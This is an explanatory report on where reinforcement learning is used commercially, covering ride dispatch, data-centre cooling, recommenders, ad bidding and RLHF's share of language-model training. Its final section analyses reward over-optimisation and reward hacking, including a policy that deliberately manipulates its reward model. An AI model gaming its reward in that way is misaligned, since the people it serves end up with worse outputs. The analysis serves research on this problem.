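DiDi tested the new dispatcher for two weeks in five cities, switching every three hours between it and a standard algorithm that ignored long-term effects. Across about 12 million calls, driver income was 1.3 per cent higher under the new dispatcher, and the completion rate was 0.4 per cent higher. Income rose by 2.0 per cent in one of the largest cities but fell by 0.7 per cent in a small one. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that matching that ignores long-term effects already works well where drivers and passengers are sparse. They give no margins of error for these figures, so the results in the small cities may be due to chance.

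The test probably understates the benefit because it switched algorithms every three hours, and drivers placed well by one algorithm are still there when the other takes over. In December 2021 DiDi adopted the dispatcher fully in one large city, and a comparison with 36 other cities estimated the gain at about 5.3 per cent. This evidence is weaker than the test because it covers one city over a short period and DiDi did not disclose the measure, which combined several performance figures. The dispatcher handled hundreds of thousands of requests a day there. Rawat's table gives DiDi's scale as tens of millions of orders a day, which fits the company's dispatching as a whole better than this system.

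### Cooling data centres and other buildings

Cooling suits reinforcement learning better than most physical tasks because energy use can serve directly as the reward. In 2018 Google announced that AI was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how possible actions will affect energy use, and the system picks the action predicted to use the least energy while staying within its safety limits. The data centre's local controls check the action again, and operators can switch back to the previous control rules at any time.

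The energy needed per unit of cooling was 12 per cent below the historical baseline at launch and about 30 per cent below it nine months later. A comparison with a historical baseline cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of other changes, so it is uncertain how much of the saving the AI caused.

It is also unclear whether this was reinforcement learning. The announcement never uses the term, and Rawat does not count the system without public proof that it was more than predictive control, in which a controller uses a model of the equipment to plan ahead. But Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, write that the core of their reinforcement learning algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres. Most of them worked at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind, so this is good evidence that the data-centre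 system also used reinforcement learning, though "similar" leaves some doubt.

Luo and colleagues tested their method on the cooling plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the policy uses 50 measurements to choose 12 settings. For each of 100,000 possible combinations, an ensemble of neural networks predicts the energy use and the effect on 24 quantities that have to stay within limits. The policy discards any combination that might break a limit, with a margin for the networks' uncertainty, and usually takes the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. Occasionally it tries another to gather new data.

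In each trial, the policy alternated daily with controls from Trane, which supplied the building management system. Rawat adds that the researchers ignored the two hours after each change and compared only periods with similar weather and demand. The policy saved 9 per cent of energy at one site and 13 per cent at the other. This design is much stronger than a comparison with past years, but two sites are too few to tell how well the method would work in buildings generally.

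A simpler method can achieve similar savings. Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, let a controller vary fans and water valves at random within safe limits on a Google server floor. Three hours of data were enough to fit a linear model of how temperature and air pressure respond, which the controller then used to plan ahead. In tests of about a day, it cost 6 to 9 per cent less to run than the existing controls. The method is labelled predictive control in the title and reinforcement learning in the abstract, so a count of reinforcement learning deployments can depend heavily on which label is used.

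Reinforcement learning has not become routine in data centre cooling. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that reinforcement learning cut fan energy use by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent in one pilot region. Most data centres still use controllers that people tune by hand, according to *Data Center Cooling System Optimization* (2025).

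### Choosing videos on YouTube

In YouTube's recommender, several systems each select a short list of videos, and another model ranks all of these videos to build the page the user sees. Rawat describes how YouTube trained one of the selection systems with reinforcement learning, in work published in 2019. The system's policy gives every video a probability that depends on what the user has watched.

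This policy learns from records of what earlier recommenders showed, so its training data is biased towards the videos they favoured. YouTube corrects for this by weighting each record by the new policy's probability of choosing the video divided by the old system's. If the old system chose a video 2 per cent of the time and the new policy would choose it 4 per cent of the time, the record counts double. YouTube caps the weights at about 20, because a few very large ones would make training erratic. When it raised the cap to about 150, watch time fell by 0.5 per cent.

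Another correction accounts for the fact that users see several videos at once. It multiplies each update by

K × (1 − π)^(K − 1)

where π is the policy's current probability for the video and K is the number of videos, which YouTube set to 16. The multiplier is close to 16 for a video that the policy almost never picks, 3.3 at a probability of 10 per cent, and nearly zero at 50 per cent. Training therefore stops pushing up videos that will almost certainly appear anyway and gives other candidates a chance.

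In live tests, correcting for the old systems' choices nearly tripled the nominations of videos from outside the historically top ranks but had no significant effect on watch time. Correcting for several videos at once raised watch time by 0.85 per cent, while the number of videos viewed fell slightly. Each test compared the policy with its previous version, so the results show the effect of the corrections, not of adopting reinforcement learning. YouTube also did not test whether considering a recommendation's effect on later viewing helped. Watch time is a proxy reward, since people may watch for longer without being better served. Rawat notes that the published results include no measures of safety, quality or diversity.

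### What the systems have in common

All these systems make one kind of decision very often and record what happens. They also control very little directly. DiDi's policy supplies values to a matching algorithm, YouTube's selects candidate videos for another model to rank, and the cooling policies set targets for equipment that still has its own controllers. Meta gave reinforcement learning the least control, in its system for advertising bids. Its engineers trained neural networks on about 1.2 billion logged steps, used them to adjust about two dozen numbers in an existing bidding formula, and then discarded the networks.

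Building around an existing system limits the damage a bad policy can do and often leaves a fallback. It also limits the gain, because the existing system is usually already good. Meta's improvement of less than 0.2 per cent is worthwhile across tens of billions of advertisements, but at an ordinary company it would not cover the cost of the engineers. This helps explain why nearly all of Rawat's cases come from a few very large technology companies.

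Rawat describes one exception, a Chinese budget hotel chain whose policy recommended an average discount at each stage of the booking period. In a pilot at five Shanghai hotels, revenue per available room was 11.8 per cent higher than in a comparison group built from 271 other hotels. The policy chose among three discount levels, so managers could read its recommendations in a simple table. Smaller companies can evidently benefit too, at least where their pricing is not already close to optimal.

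### What companies leave out

Most of this evidence comes from companies' accounts of their own systems, and companies choose what to publish. Alibaba's inventory system shows how much selection can matter. In a pilot on a hand-picked tenth of its international products, the time stock spent in warehouses fell by 9.5 days. When Alibaba extended the system to all its international products, the reduction was one day, although the company had also changed its method of comparison.

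Companies have little reason to write about projects that failed or systems they later switched off, so nobody can calculate a success rate from published cases. A paper also describes a system at one moment, so DiDi's 2022 account is no evidence that the same dispatcher is running today. Other companies may use reinforcement learning in secret. A trading firm would have good reason to hide a profitable policy, so the absence of live trading from Rawat's list is only weak evidence that traders do not use the method. The public record therefore probably overstates the typical gain and understates the number of uses.

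### Why wider use stalled

Lazic and colleagues wrote in 2018 that unexpected events, limited data and the risk of expensive failures made it hard to use reinforcement learning on physical systems. Later work supports this and describes other obstacles.

Exploration is expensive when it affects real customers or equipment. Meta collected training data for its bidding policy by making small random changes to its bids on part of its traffic for two weeks. This reduced performance there by about half a per cent, roughly three times the improvement the finished policy later brought. Larger changes would have produced more informative data, but a poorly trained bidding policy can lose millions of dollars within hours.

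Records of ordinary operation are a poor substitute for exploration. Lazic and colleagues compared two models for controlling cooling, one trained on three hours of deliberate exploration and the other on a week of ordinary operation. The second model had 56 times as much data, but cooling cost about 7 per cent more with it, because the existing controllers had kept conditions so steady that the data contained little information about the effects of other settings.

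A policy can explore in a simulator without disrupting the real system, but it may learn to suit the simulator instead. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) examine such a case at a research factory in Darmstadt. Its heating network has a boiler, heat storage and two engines that produce both heat and electricity. Researchers built a detailed simulator, calibrated it with real measurements and trained a policy with PPO. They then compared the policy with the factory's fixed rules, first in simulation for 90 days and then in the real network for three days.

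| Measure | Rules, simulation | Learned policy, simulation | Rules, real network | Learned policy, real network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean engine running time (hours; longer means less wear) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
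| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

In simulation, the learned policy did better than the rules on every measure except wear. In the real network, it did better only on emissions, and its temperature shortfall was more than three times that of the rules. The test lasted only three days and the real runs began from different conditions, so the small differences in cost and emissions may not mean much, but the large temperature shortfall is harder to attribute to these limitations.

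The factory also shows how hard it can be to specify a reward. Its operators want low costs, reliable heat, high efficiency and little wear, but only costs are measured in money. The researchers therefore had to choose weights for the other aims, using the existing rules as a guide. In their cooling trials, Luo and colleagues also found it very hard to set suitable penalties for breaking a limit, so they filtered out risky actions instead.

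Delayed outcomes made the factory's problem worse. A controller can save money by storing heat and running the engines when electricity prices are favourable, but the savings may come hours later. The learned policy missed this opportunity, leaving one engine off permanently and repeatedly switching the storage between charging and discharging. Lademann and colleagues suggest this happened because the policy had no forecasts to plan with and its training gave too little weight to later rewards.

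Even where reinforcement learning works, a simpler method may do as well. Rawat reports that on classic inventory problems, deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, matches good rules of thumb only after extensive tuning and often does worse than specialised methods. In the survey's own simulation of a two-stage supply chain, a general-purpose algorithm cost 211 per period after 500 rounds of experience, compared with 9.8 for a simple restocking rule and 6.6 for the best possible policy. Five hundred rounds is very little for a neural network that starts untrained, but a real shop that places one order a day would need well over a year to collect them.

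Alibaba avoided this problem by building the simple rule into its policy. The network chooses a target stock level, and the order is the target minus whatever is already in stock or on its way. In Alibaba's tests with PPO, engineers had to try 7 training set-ups before beating a rival method with the rule built in, compared with 32 without it.

Companies also struggle to judge a new policy before they use it. Rawat simulated a shop that had to rank six discount policies from old records. The best policy mostly charged full price. But the records came from a period of random discounts, which customers had come to expect, so the records contained few cases like those the best policy would produce. A standard method's ranking had almost no correlation with the true one (−0.04). With records from seven past policies, the correlation rose to 0.70.

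These difficulties grow when a system deals with people. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses health apps that learn when to send someone a helpful prompt. Such an app gets few chances to learn about each person, who may delete it after several badly timed messages. Phones, health services and habits also change within a few years, so data from one version of the app may be a poor guide for the next.

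### Why language models were easier

Several of these obstacles did not apply to language models. The policy is capable from the start, so reinforcement learning only has to improve it. Trial answers also take little computing time, and bad ones do no harm because they go to a reward model instead of a customer. InstructGPT's policies generated 256,000 answers during reinforcement learning. The cooling system that Luo and colleagues tested collected about 10,000 examples a month, so it would have needed more than two years to gather as many, and its mistakes could have affected people in the building.

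Reinforcement learning from human feedback produces a finished model rather than a controller that keeps learning while in use. Before any customer sees an answer, the developer can test the model, return to an earlier version or decide not to release it. Engineers can likewise check a chip layout before it is manufactured. One language model can serve millions of customers with different needs, whereas a cooling policy has to learn from data on each new building.

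Specifying a reward is still a problem in RLHF, because a policy can score well on its reward model without serving users well, just as the heating policy worked in the simulator but not in the factory. RLHF also mostly leaves out delayed outcomes. The reward model scores an answer as soon as it is complete, so the score does not reflect whether the advice turned out well a month later.

### The rival claim of recommendation and advertising

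Among commercial uses of reinforcement learning, the strongest competitors to RLHF are systems that choose what people see online. Many of these are contextual bandits, which observe a situation, choose an action and learn from the result, on the assumption that the choice does not affect the next situation. A news site might use one to choose a headline for each reader. Gazi and colleagues define contextual bandits as single-step reinforcement learning and list online advertising among the field's successes.

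Rawat takes a narrower view, under which reinforcement learning is appropriate only when current actions change later situations. This excludes most bandits and leaves RLHF with few rivals. Applied consistently, it would also exclude InstructGPT, whose training was a bandit problem too. The broader definition includes RLHF, even if some researchers barely accept it as reinforcement learning, so it cannot exclude bandits in recommendation and advertising merely because they have a single step.

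Even a broad definition does not cover every recommender. Many only use past examples to predict what a user will click on, and show the items with the highest predictions. This is supervised learning unless the system also tries out choices to learn from them. The size of the online advertising industry is therefore a poor guide to how widely companies use bandits, and Rawat's list of deployments does not measure that use either.

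The comparison also depends on whether one counts the people a system reaches or the difference that reinforcement learning makes. Meta's two bidding tests each covered about 50 billion ad impressions in a week, and YouTube's recommender also has a very large audience, so both systems rival chatbots in reach. But Meta's bidding worked almost as well before reinforcement learning, whereas labellers preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only on demonstrations 73 per cent of the time. Preference and revenue are different measures, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that reinforcement learning contributes much more to a chatbot than to an advertising system that was already good.

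## Spending, computing and training recipes in language-model development

Measures of RLHF's commercial importance give widely different results. Models trained with RLHF have about a billion users, but much of the money developers spend on human expertise now buys other kinds of work, and most of the computing used for reinforcement learning probably goes to RLVR.

### People reached

OpenAI serves around one billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, and has used RLHF to train ChatGPT since its release. Few other confirmed uses of reinforcement learning probably reach as many people, apart from those at companies such as YouTube and Meta.

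However, the number of users does not show how much of the models' commercial success is due to RLHF. The same billion people use models that have also gone through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and, more recently, RLVR, so one could credit any of these stages with the whole number. A better test would compare the sales of two chatbots that differ only in whether they had RLHF, but no company has published such a comparison. The closest evidence is still that labellers preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only on demonstrations, which does not show what customers would pay for.

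### What developers pay for human work

In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments, human comparisons cost more than computing, but both were cheap. Developers now buy human work from specialised suppliers, the largest of which have annual revenues of around a billion dollars or more.

One of these suppliers, Mercor, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in the whole of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91 per cent of that revenue came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

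Gross revenue is everything that customers pay. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, adds that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, who therefore received roughly $400 million in six months. The investment research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's gross revenue had reached an annual rate of $3 billion by the end of October 2026, up from $760 million at the end of 2025.

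Figures for Mercor's main rivals are older and less certain. Surge AI took in over $1 billion in 2024 and Scale AI took in $870 million, according to the Reuters report *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion* (Vinn and Hu, 2025). In January 2026, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) still put Surge's revenue at close to $1 billion a year, so it is unclear whether Surge has grown. The same piece put Scale's 2024 revenue at more than $1.4 billion, which is hard to believe. Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that Scale took in just under $1 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion over its entire history. If both of those figures are right, $1.4 billion in 2024 would leave only about $100 million for 2016 to 2023.

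Adding these revenues would not give the amount spent on RLHF. Scale also builds software for companies and governments, and Scale AI's *Scale's Next Era* (2026) mentions two US military contracts worth nearly $200 million. Besides preference comparisons, data suppliers sell demonstrations, tests of finished models and, in Scale's case, recordings for training robots. None of the companies says how much of its revenue comes from preference comparisons.

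Total supplier revenue is too broad a measure in some ways, but it would also miss human judgements that developers collect themselves. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human-data team and that xAI has hired tutors directly since it started. A company with a popular product can also learn from its users' behaviour at little extra cost.

As a guide to scale, Surge and Scale together took in about $1.9 billion from all their customers in 2024. OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development that year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. In 2017, human work cost more than computing. It has since become a large business, but computing now costs much more.

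### From ranking answers to building tasks

The labellers for InstructGPT mostly wrote answers and ranked the models' answers. Experts who work for data suppliers now often write tests for models. Kourabi and Patel describe contractors who design a task, write the expected solution and specify how to score an attempt. Some also grade the model's answers, as labellers did before.

The scoring often uses a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A lawyer who writes a task about reviewing a lease might give three points for noticing that the tenant cannot end the lease early, two for explaining the consequences and one for suggesting new wording. Another language model can check each answer against the list and add up the points. The lawyer writes the rubric once, and training can use it to score thousands of attempts.

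Rubrics do not fit neatly into either RLHF or RLVR. A lawyer who writes a rubric determines the reward through her judgement, but she does not compare answers, and no reward model learns from her choices. But deciding whether an explanation is adequate takes more judgement than running a unit test. A figure for "human feedback" could reasonably include or exclude this work, and the choice would change the total substantially.

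Programming tasks need even less human judgement. Kourabi and Patel explain how SWE-rebench, a public collection of tasks, turns old software changes into exercises:

1. It starts with about 450,000 proposed changes from 30,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.
2. It keeps changes that programmers accepted, that fixed a clearly described problem and that came with tests.
3. A language model writes instructions for installing each project, so that the tests can run automatically.
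4. The software runs the tests before and after the programmer's fix. At least one test must fail before the fix, every failing test must pass after it, and no test that passed before may fail.

Filtering leaves 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5 per cent of the original changes. During training, a model is given the faulty program and receives a reward if its repair passes the tests. Programmers wrote the original tests, but nobody has to judge which of two repairs is better. DeepSeek used 24,667 tasks from GitHub in training its V3.2 model.

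Suppliers also sell environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practise. A simple one may be a copy of a food-delivery website where the model has to place an order. Kourabi and Patel say the usual price is about $20,000 per website and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds. More complex environments combine email, messaging and programming tools, so a simulated colleague can change the request halfway through a task.

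A task or environment stays useful for longer than a preference comparison. A comparison concerns two particular answers, and it becomes less useful as the policy moves on to different kinds of answer. A copy of a website works equally well for training the next model, and Kourabi and Patel note that developers reuse these environments. This may help explain why developers will pay so much for them. According to 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, analysts at SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Kourabi and Patel's article, said in July 2026 that leading laboratories would pay over $10,000 for one of the best programming tasks, which may take an engineer a whole day to design.

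The same analysts put the laboratories' combined 2026 budgets for environment data at well over $10 billion. That is several times the known revenue of Mercor, Surge and Scale, so it should be treated as a rough estimate. The budgets may include in-house work, and companies do not always spend what they budget.

Pay for people who train models has risen with their expertise. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, lists rates advertised by recruiters of $400 an hour for a civil rights lawyer, $170 for a physicist and up to $120 for a software engineer. Average pay may be much lower than these advertised rates.

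硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes a similar change among Chinese developers, from labelling data to buying tasks, environments and verifiers (programs that check answers). A record of someone's actions in an application can cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and a complete record of a piece of office work about 10,000 yuan. Buyers have become more careful. They train models with and without a supplier's data to see whether it helps, and have blacklisted some suppliers whose data was messy.

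Mercor's chief executive now presents the company mainly as a supplier of tests and training. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), which announces a $750 million investment, describes a network of more than five million experts, custom evaluations and realistic environments in which models can practise. Mercor also bought Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. The announcement does not mention ranking answers, but that omission is only weak evidence about what most of the experts do, because an announcement to investors tends to emphasise the newest part of a business.

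Preference comparisons remain in use. 茄子 describes Surge, one of the largest suppliers, as a specialist in high-quality RLHF and expert preference data. Comparisons are now also used to test models. In OpenAI's GDPval, which covers more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, experts choose between a model's work and a human professional's. These choices measure the model's performance, so paying for them is not spending on RLHF.

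### The growth in computing

The change is much clearer in computing. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training, including reinforcement learning, rises from 5 per cent of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55 per cent in late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67 to 7 per cent. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces the chart. The figures for the later quarters are forecasts, and neither company publishes such a breakdown.

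The companies can do more pretraining even as its share of their computing falls. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between 2023 and 2025. If the two companies' combined computing grew by the same factor over the period of the chart, they would have used about 1.8 times as much computing for pretraining at the end as at the start, and nearly 190 times as much for post-training.

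It is also uncertain how much of this computing went into models that customers use. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites press reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. A large share for post-training may therefore partly reflect how many ideas researchers were testing.

Figures for individual models don't have this problem because they cover only the final training run. Lambert compares the GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) used for pretraining and reinforcement learning in three models.

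| Model | Pretraining (million GPU-hours) | Reinforcement learning (million GPU-hours) | Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 | 0.14 | About 5% |
| Reflection's Beam (October 2026) | Under 4.1 | About 7.1 | Over 1.7 times |
| Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | About 0.11 | About 0.44 | About 4 times |

The ratio for Inkling 2 Small is the least certain, because Thinking Machines published the length of pretraining but not the number of chips, which Lambert estimated. He also warns that GPU-hours exaggerate the amount of calculation in reinforcement learning. During this stage, a model spends much of its time generating answers one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's capacity idle. The ratios of actual calculation are therefore lower than those in the table, but this is unlikely to explain a rise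 from 5 per cent to more than 170 per cent.

Three models are too few to show what every developer does, and some developers shifted computing towards post-training later than others. Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen team was spending about 5 per cent as much computing on post-training as on pretraining. They thought the figure was probably even lower for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025. OpenAI made the shift earlier. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 took less computing to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI expected a better return from extra post-training than from extra pretraining.

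None of these figures separates RLHF from other reinforcement learning, but RLHF probably accounts for a small part of them. Lambert says the largest current runs train models on agent tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions with software tools, across about a million environments. Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, about 400 times the number of answers that InstructGPT's policies generated. People could have judged only a tiny fraction of these attempts. A reward model could in principle have scored them all, but rewards for such tasks usually come from tests and other checks.

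Over-optimisation is another reason. If Karpathy is right that developers have to stop RLHF early, only a limited amount of computing is useful for it, and adding chips would only bring the model to the stopping point sooner. Developers can train for longer with a reward that is harder to exploit, although checked rewards have weaknesses of their own.

Computing is a poor measure of how much RLHF is worth, because it depends on how long the model's outputs take to generate. A short reply takes seconds, while an attempt to repair a large program can take hours. A brief stage of preference training could determine whether people enjoy using a chatbot and still account for very little of the computing used.

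### Where preferences enter recent recipes

Published training recipes show more directly what RLHF now does. Lambert describes several, and the role of preferences in them has changed considerably since InstructGPT.

| Model | Main stages after pretraining | Where preferences enter |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Demonstrations, reward model, PPO | In the reward for all the reinforcement learning |
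| Tülu 3 (2024) | Demonstrations, preference pairs, RLVR | In the middle stage, through DPO |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Reasoning examples, RLVR, more examples, mixed reinforcement learning | In the last stage, through reward models |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (2026) | General examples, specialist models, combination into one model | No separate stage |

Tülu 3, an open training recipe that Lambert helped develop, begins with about a million examples of good answers, most of them written by other language models. It then uses roughly a million preference pairs, which mainly improve the model's conversation. The last stage, RLVR, uses only about 10,000 prompts to strengthen skills such as mathematics. Preferences play a large role, but the recipe applies them through DPO, so RLVR is its only clear case of reinforcement learning.

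RLVR plays a much larger part in DeepSeek-R1. Its developers first trained the model on more than 100,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning, and then ran RLVR on reasoning problems until its scores stopped improving. They then used this model to generate many solutions, kept the good ones and added general material, which gave about 800,000 examples for another round of supervised training. Only the final stage, a recognisable form of RLHF, used preferences. It combined checked rewards for reasoning problems with reward models for general requests, to polish the model before release.

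Several developers adopted a different structure in 2026, following MiMo-V2-Flash from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. They make several copies of a model and train each to specialise in one area, such as programming or mathematics, using further examples and extensive reinforcement learning. The specialists then serve as teachers for a single final model. The final model writes an answer, a suitable teacher calculates the probability it would have given each token, and training moves the final model's probabilities towards the teacher's. Moonshot AI used nine specialists for Kimi K3, and DeepSeek used more than ten for DeepSeek V4.

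In this structure, a developer could use RLHF to train one specialist, perhaps for conversation or writing. The final model would then learn people's preferences indirectly, by imitating that specialist. Recipes vary, however. GLM-5, another Chinese model from 2026, goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before its final round of imitation.

In Lambert's general outline of modern post-training, a reward model or another language model may judge the answers in the preference stage, so the preferences do not necessarily come from people. Such a judge costs far less than a human labeller and can produce the same kind of comparison. A recipe that contains DPO or a reward model may therefore involve much less human feedback than its name suggests.

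These recipes also come mostly from developers that publish their models' weights. Lambert notes that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products earn most of the revenue, may use preferences quite differently from DeepSeek or Xiaomi.

### How far the claim still holds

The claim that RLHF is the main commercial use of reinforcement learning was most accurate when ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. ChatGPT was based on the method used for InstructGPT, in which all the reinforcement learning was RLHF. RLHF improved the product enough that labellers could easily see the difference, and the product soon had a mass market. Advertising and recommendation systems had already reached as many people, but they had gained far less from reinforcement learning, at least in published tests.

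By late 2026, language models had probably become the largest commercial use of reinforcement learning by computing, and no other use is known to come close. But most of that computing probably goes to RLVR and agent tasks, and spending on human expertise has moved in the same direction, as has customers' spending. Programming is the area where tests can most easily replace human preferences, and SemiAnalysis analysts quoted by 许 estimate that it brings in more than 70 per cent of the revenue that leading laboratories earn from their APIs, the services that connect a model to other companies' software.

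Over-optimisation in RLHF comes from errors in a learned model of human approval, so it matters whether training uses such a model or a check on whether an answer is correct. A broader definition of RLHF would lose this distinction. If human feedback included every rubric that a lawyer writes and every task that an engineer designs, nearly all the reinforcement learning in language models would depend on it, which would make the original claim true. But the definition would then also cover unit tests, which programmers write, and even the rules of Go, which people invented.

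RLHF could still be the most valuable part of training a consumer chatbot, because many requests have no answer that a program can check. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI gives the consumer version of ChatGPT additional post-training to shape its behaviour, but they do not say how much of this uses human preferences. Laboratories could settle much of the question by publishing how they divide reinforcement learning between learned and program-checked rewards, how many comparisons they buy, and how many of those come from people, but no leading laboratory has yet done so.

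## Mathematical analyses of optimising an imperfect reward

Developers who use a learned reward still have to decide how hard to optimise it, however small RLHF's share of training has become. Mathematical models can show which kinds of error in the learned reward only limit the improvement in true reward and which can reverse it.

### True quality plus noise

Even when a reward model is accurate on average, optimising against it can favour answers whose scores are too high. Suppose that 16 answers to a prompt are equally good, and that each score contains a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring answer is then the one with the largest positive error, and its score will typically be about 1.8 points too high.

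Real answers also differ in quality, so a high score is usually at least partly deserved. The simplest model of this is

proxy = V + X

where V is the true reward and X is noise, an error that is independent of V. Assume that both follow normal distributions, and measure both from their averages under the reference model, so that each has a mean of zero. To find the expected true reward of an answer with a given score, define

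b = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

and split V into b × proxy and a remainder. The covariance between the remainder and the proxy is Var(V) − b × (Var(V) + Var(X)), which is zero. For normal variables like these, zero covariance means independence, so the remainder averages zero at every score. Therefore

expected true gain = proxy gain × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If quality and noise have equal variances, a proxy gain of 4 yields a true gain of 2. If the noise has three times the variance of quality, the same proxy gain yields a true gain of 1. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that the formula also holds approximately for non-normal noise, if the noise stays within a narrow range.

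A reward model with this much noise can still do reasonably well in tests. With equal variances, it would rank 75 per cent of pairs correctly. InstructGPT's reward models matched labellers' choices slightly less often than that, although those choices are an imperfect record of quality.

In this model, the fraction b is always positive, so a higher score always means higher expected quality, even if much of the apparent gain is not real. A developer who faced only this kind of error should discount the scores but keep optimising. If true reward falls, there must be another cause.

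### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can make a measure diverge from the goal it represents. The examples in the table mostly follow Gao and colleagues' discussion of reward models.

| Goodhart effect | How the proxy fails | Example in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects noise | The winning answer has a lucky error |
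| Extremal | Optimisation reaches cases where the usual relationship no longer holds | Longer answers were better in the training data, but the policy now writes far longer ones |
| Causal | The policy changes something that accompanies quality without causing it | Informative answers tend to be long, so the policy adds padding |
| Adversarial | An agent with other goals exploits the measure | A capable policy deliberately manipulates the reward model |

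The regressional effect is the one described by the noise model, and it occurs with any inexact measure. Manheim and Garrabrant say the extremal effect can arise because the proxy is a simplification that fits ordinary cases well and extreme ones badly, or because the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. A simple example of the causal effect is a teacher who alters pupils' grades, which raises the measure without improving what the pupils have learned. For the adversarial effect, they cite the story of a bounty on cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed the snakes.

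Gao and colleagues saw true reward, as measured by a gold reward model, fall in their experiments, and attributed this mainly to the extremal effect. They expected the causal effect to behave much like noise, and thought their models were not capable enough for the adversarial effect to occur.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example of how easily true reward can fall. Three possible answers have true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 60 per cent quality and 40 per cent an irrelevant feature, on which the answers rate 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. Their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores slightly higher than the best.

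Suppose the reference model gives these answers with probabilities of 50, 49 and 1 per cent. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.94, so the reward model would look excellent in a test on ordinary answers. The formula for the best KL-penalised policy gives the following results as developers reduce λ, the penalty on drift.

| λ | Best answer | Middle answer | Worst answer | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
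|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.552 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 79% | 19% | 2% | 0.594 | 0.83 |
| 0.03 | 95% | 1% | 4% | 0.620 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 87% | 0% | 13% | 0.623 | 0.84 |
| 0.005 | 48% | 0% | 52% | 0.630 | 0.64 |
| 0.002 | Under 1% | 0% | Over 99% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

At first, optimisation mostly replaces the middle answer with the best one, and true reward rises. Once the middle answer is gone, the only way to increase the proxy reward further is to replace the best answer with the worst. The proxy reward rises throughout, but most of the increase comes early, and true reward falls as the proxy gains its last few hundredths of a point.

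Over-optimisation begins here as soon as true reward passes its peak. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter test for reward hacking. The proxy must correlate with true reward under the starting policy, and optimising it must produce a policy with lower true reward than the starting policy. In the table, the policy at λ = 0.01 is already past its peak true reward but does not meet this condition, which is met only at λ = 0.005.

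### Errors with heavy tails

The size of the largest errors also matters. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns, for example, occasionally include gains or losses many times larger than usual. Normal distributions have light tails, so such extremes almost never occur.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that heavy tails can make a KL limit useless. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail and a finite average under the reference model, then for any target average proxy reward and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

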